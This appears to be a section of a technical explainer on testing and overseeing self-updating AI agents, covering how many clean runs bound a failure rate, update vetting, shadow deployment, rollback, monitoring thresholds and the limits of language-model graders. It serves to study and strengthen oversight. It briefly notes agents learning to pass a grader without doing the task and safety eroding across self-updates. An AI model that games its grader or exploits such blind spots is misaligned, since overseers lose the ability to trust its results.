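If an agent fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%. An agent with a failure rate of 1% or more would therefore complete 300 clean runs less than one time in 20, so 300 clean runs support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. To support a rate below p with the same confidence, an operator needs about 3/p clean runs.

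| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Human judging at two minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 hour |
| 5% | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |

Ten hours is five times the total human set-up time in the invented warehouse example. That example includes half an hour for judging, which is enough for 15 runs. If all 15 succeed, the agent's true failure rate could still be as high as 18%.

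An operator can decide in advance to allow one failure, but the test then needs 473 runs to support the same 1% limit. If an engineer fixes the robot after a failure, the count starts again, because the fixed robot is a different agent.

The result applies only to conditions like those in the test. Three hundred runs with the same bag on the same afternoon provide much less evidence than 300 runs under varied conditions, because one favourable condition may explain all the results. Even a random sample contains few rare cases. If 2% of orders include unusual requests, about six of 300 runs will involve them, and six successes out of six are compatible with a 39% failure rate on such orders. Somebody therefore has to add more runs with these requests.

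Comparing two agents can take even more runs. An operator needs about 900 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 85% to 80%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. With only 50 runs of each, the operator would miss many cases of forgetting or negative transfer.

### When the agent keeps changing

Every change to an agent's weights or memory produces an untested version. Repeating the 300 runs after each of ten updates would take 100 hours of judging and give a bad version more chances to pass. If all ten versions had a failure rate of exactly 1%, the chance that at least one of them passed would be about 40%.

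Zhao and colleagues repeated their safety test every 20 steps. Compliance with harmful requests rose sharply at the start, then stayed high, and no model returned to its original level. This suggests testing most often just after an agent starts learning. Later tests still matter, because safety continued to decline in experiments of more than 800 steps.

An automated check before each update can prevent some of the damage, but it can only use the evidence it gets. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin et al., 2026) gives an example from a small simulated world in which an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing some sushi. Four candidate updates earned the same reward in the same number of steps, but with two of them the agent knocked the sushi aside. A grader that receives only the reward and the number of steps can't distinguish those two from the others, whatever threshold it uses.

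DoppelVet searches for a second update that gets the same score but behaves visibly differently. It runs both updates from the same starting point and has a language model judge twice which is less safe, swapping their order the second time because order can affect the answer. If it finds no such alternative, it leaves the agent unchanged. Duan and colleagues followed 464 simple programs through ten rounds of self-updating. With the original check, 47.4% accepted at least one harmful update, versus 0.9% with DoppelVet. The benefit was smaller for customer-service agents, where the share of conversations with violations fell from 22.7% to 19.3%. The method needs an environment that a program can restore exactly, so it suits an accounting program better than a bench with real bags.

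Engineers can introduce a new version in stages. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Governed Capability Evolution* on a simulated robot arm over six rounds of upgrades. Each new version first runs in an isolated test environment. It then enters *shadow deployment*, where it receives the same inputs as the working version but the robot doesn't carry out its commands. If it passes, it takes over under monitoring, and the software can restore the previous version.

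When new versions simply replaced old ones, the robot succeeded at 72.9% of its tasks, but by the last round 60% of the activations were unsafe. With the staged process, it succeeded at 67.4% and had no unsafe activations. Shadow deployment revealed 40% of the faults that the isolated tests had missed. Restoring the old version worked in 79.8% of the cases where behaviour got worse after activation, so someone would still have had to step in about one time in five.

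A monitoring rule has to balance false alarms against missed faults. Suppose a person checks 50 random cartons a day, and the software restores the old version if at least two are badly packed. If the failure rate is 1%, the rule causes a false alarm on about 9% of days. If the rate rises to 5%, the rule has a 72% chance of catching the rise on the first day. Checking 100 cartons and requiring at least three bad ones lowers the false alarm rate to about 8% and raises the chance of first-day detection to about 88%, but takes twice as much human time.

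*Rollback* restores the earlier weights, memory and software, but it can't recover a payment to the wrong account or repair a crushed product. For such actions, the operator can require approval or set a spending limit until the new version has completed enough runs. A lesson that worked in one warehouse also needs testing before other warehouses use it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats a local success as evidence that an update is useful, but not as permission to reuse it more widely.

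### How far a program can take over the judging

Language models can already do much of the grading. In *Skill Coverage* (2026), a DeepSeek model judged whether agents had followed particular instructions and agreed with human labels in 318 of 359 cases (88.6%). In *EvoSpatial* (2026), a Gemma model agreed with people in 85.3% of cases and accepted 8% of the claims it should have rejected. It repeated its own verdict 91.3% of the time, but some of those repeated verdicts may have been wrong.

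The grader's accuracy varies greatly between models. Duan and colleagues measured how often a grader gives a harmful update a higher risk score than a harmless one, where 50% is chance. On the simple programs, GPT-4.1 scored 49% and Claude Opus 5 scored 99%. On written memories for customer service, Opus 5 scored 90%. Showing the grader a matching alternative raised the nine-model average on those memories from 68% to 83%.

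A grader with 85% to 90% agreement is not accurate enough to establish a 1% failure rate directly. Suppose it misses 8% of failures and wrongly rejects 10% of successes. If the agent fails in 1% of runs, the grader will mark about 11% as failures, and about nine in ten of those will be false alarms.

The grader can still save a lot of work if a person reviews only the runs it rejects. It would reject about 30 of 300 successful runs, and reviewing those takes one hour instead of the ten needed for all 300. If the person finds no real failures among them, the runs are evidence that the failure rate is below about 1.1%, given that the grader would catch 92% of any failures. This bound is only slightly weaker than the one from ten hours of human judging.

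This calculation assumes that the grader misses failures at random. If the grader can't distinguish a manual on top of the product from one beside it, it will miss every failure of that kind, and the 1.1% doesn't apply to those failures. Using the grader that the agent trained against is also risky, because the agent may have learned to get a passing grade without doing the task correctly. A different grader, or at least different evidence such as a photograph from another angle, makes the test more independent.

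Somebody also has to measure how often the grader misses a failure, and a good agent produces too few failures for that. A person can create some on purpose, for example by packing 50 cartons wrongly in different ways. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* tested its graders in a similar way, by replacing an agent's instructions with those for another task. The graders should then have marked every original item as lost, and two of them wrongly marked only 1.3% and 1.5% as kept. The deliberate failures can be reused for later versions of the agent, as long as the task stays the same.

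When the task changes, a person has to say what now counts as a failure and judge some of the first runs. A grader with the same general knowledge as the agent may make the same wrong guess about how a new customer wants cartons packed, and approve 300 that are packed badly.
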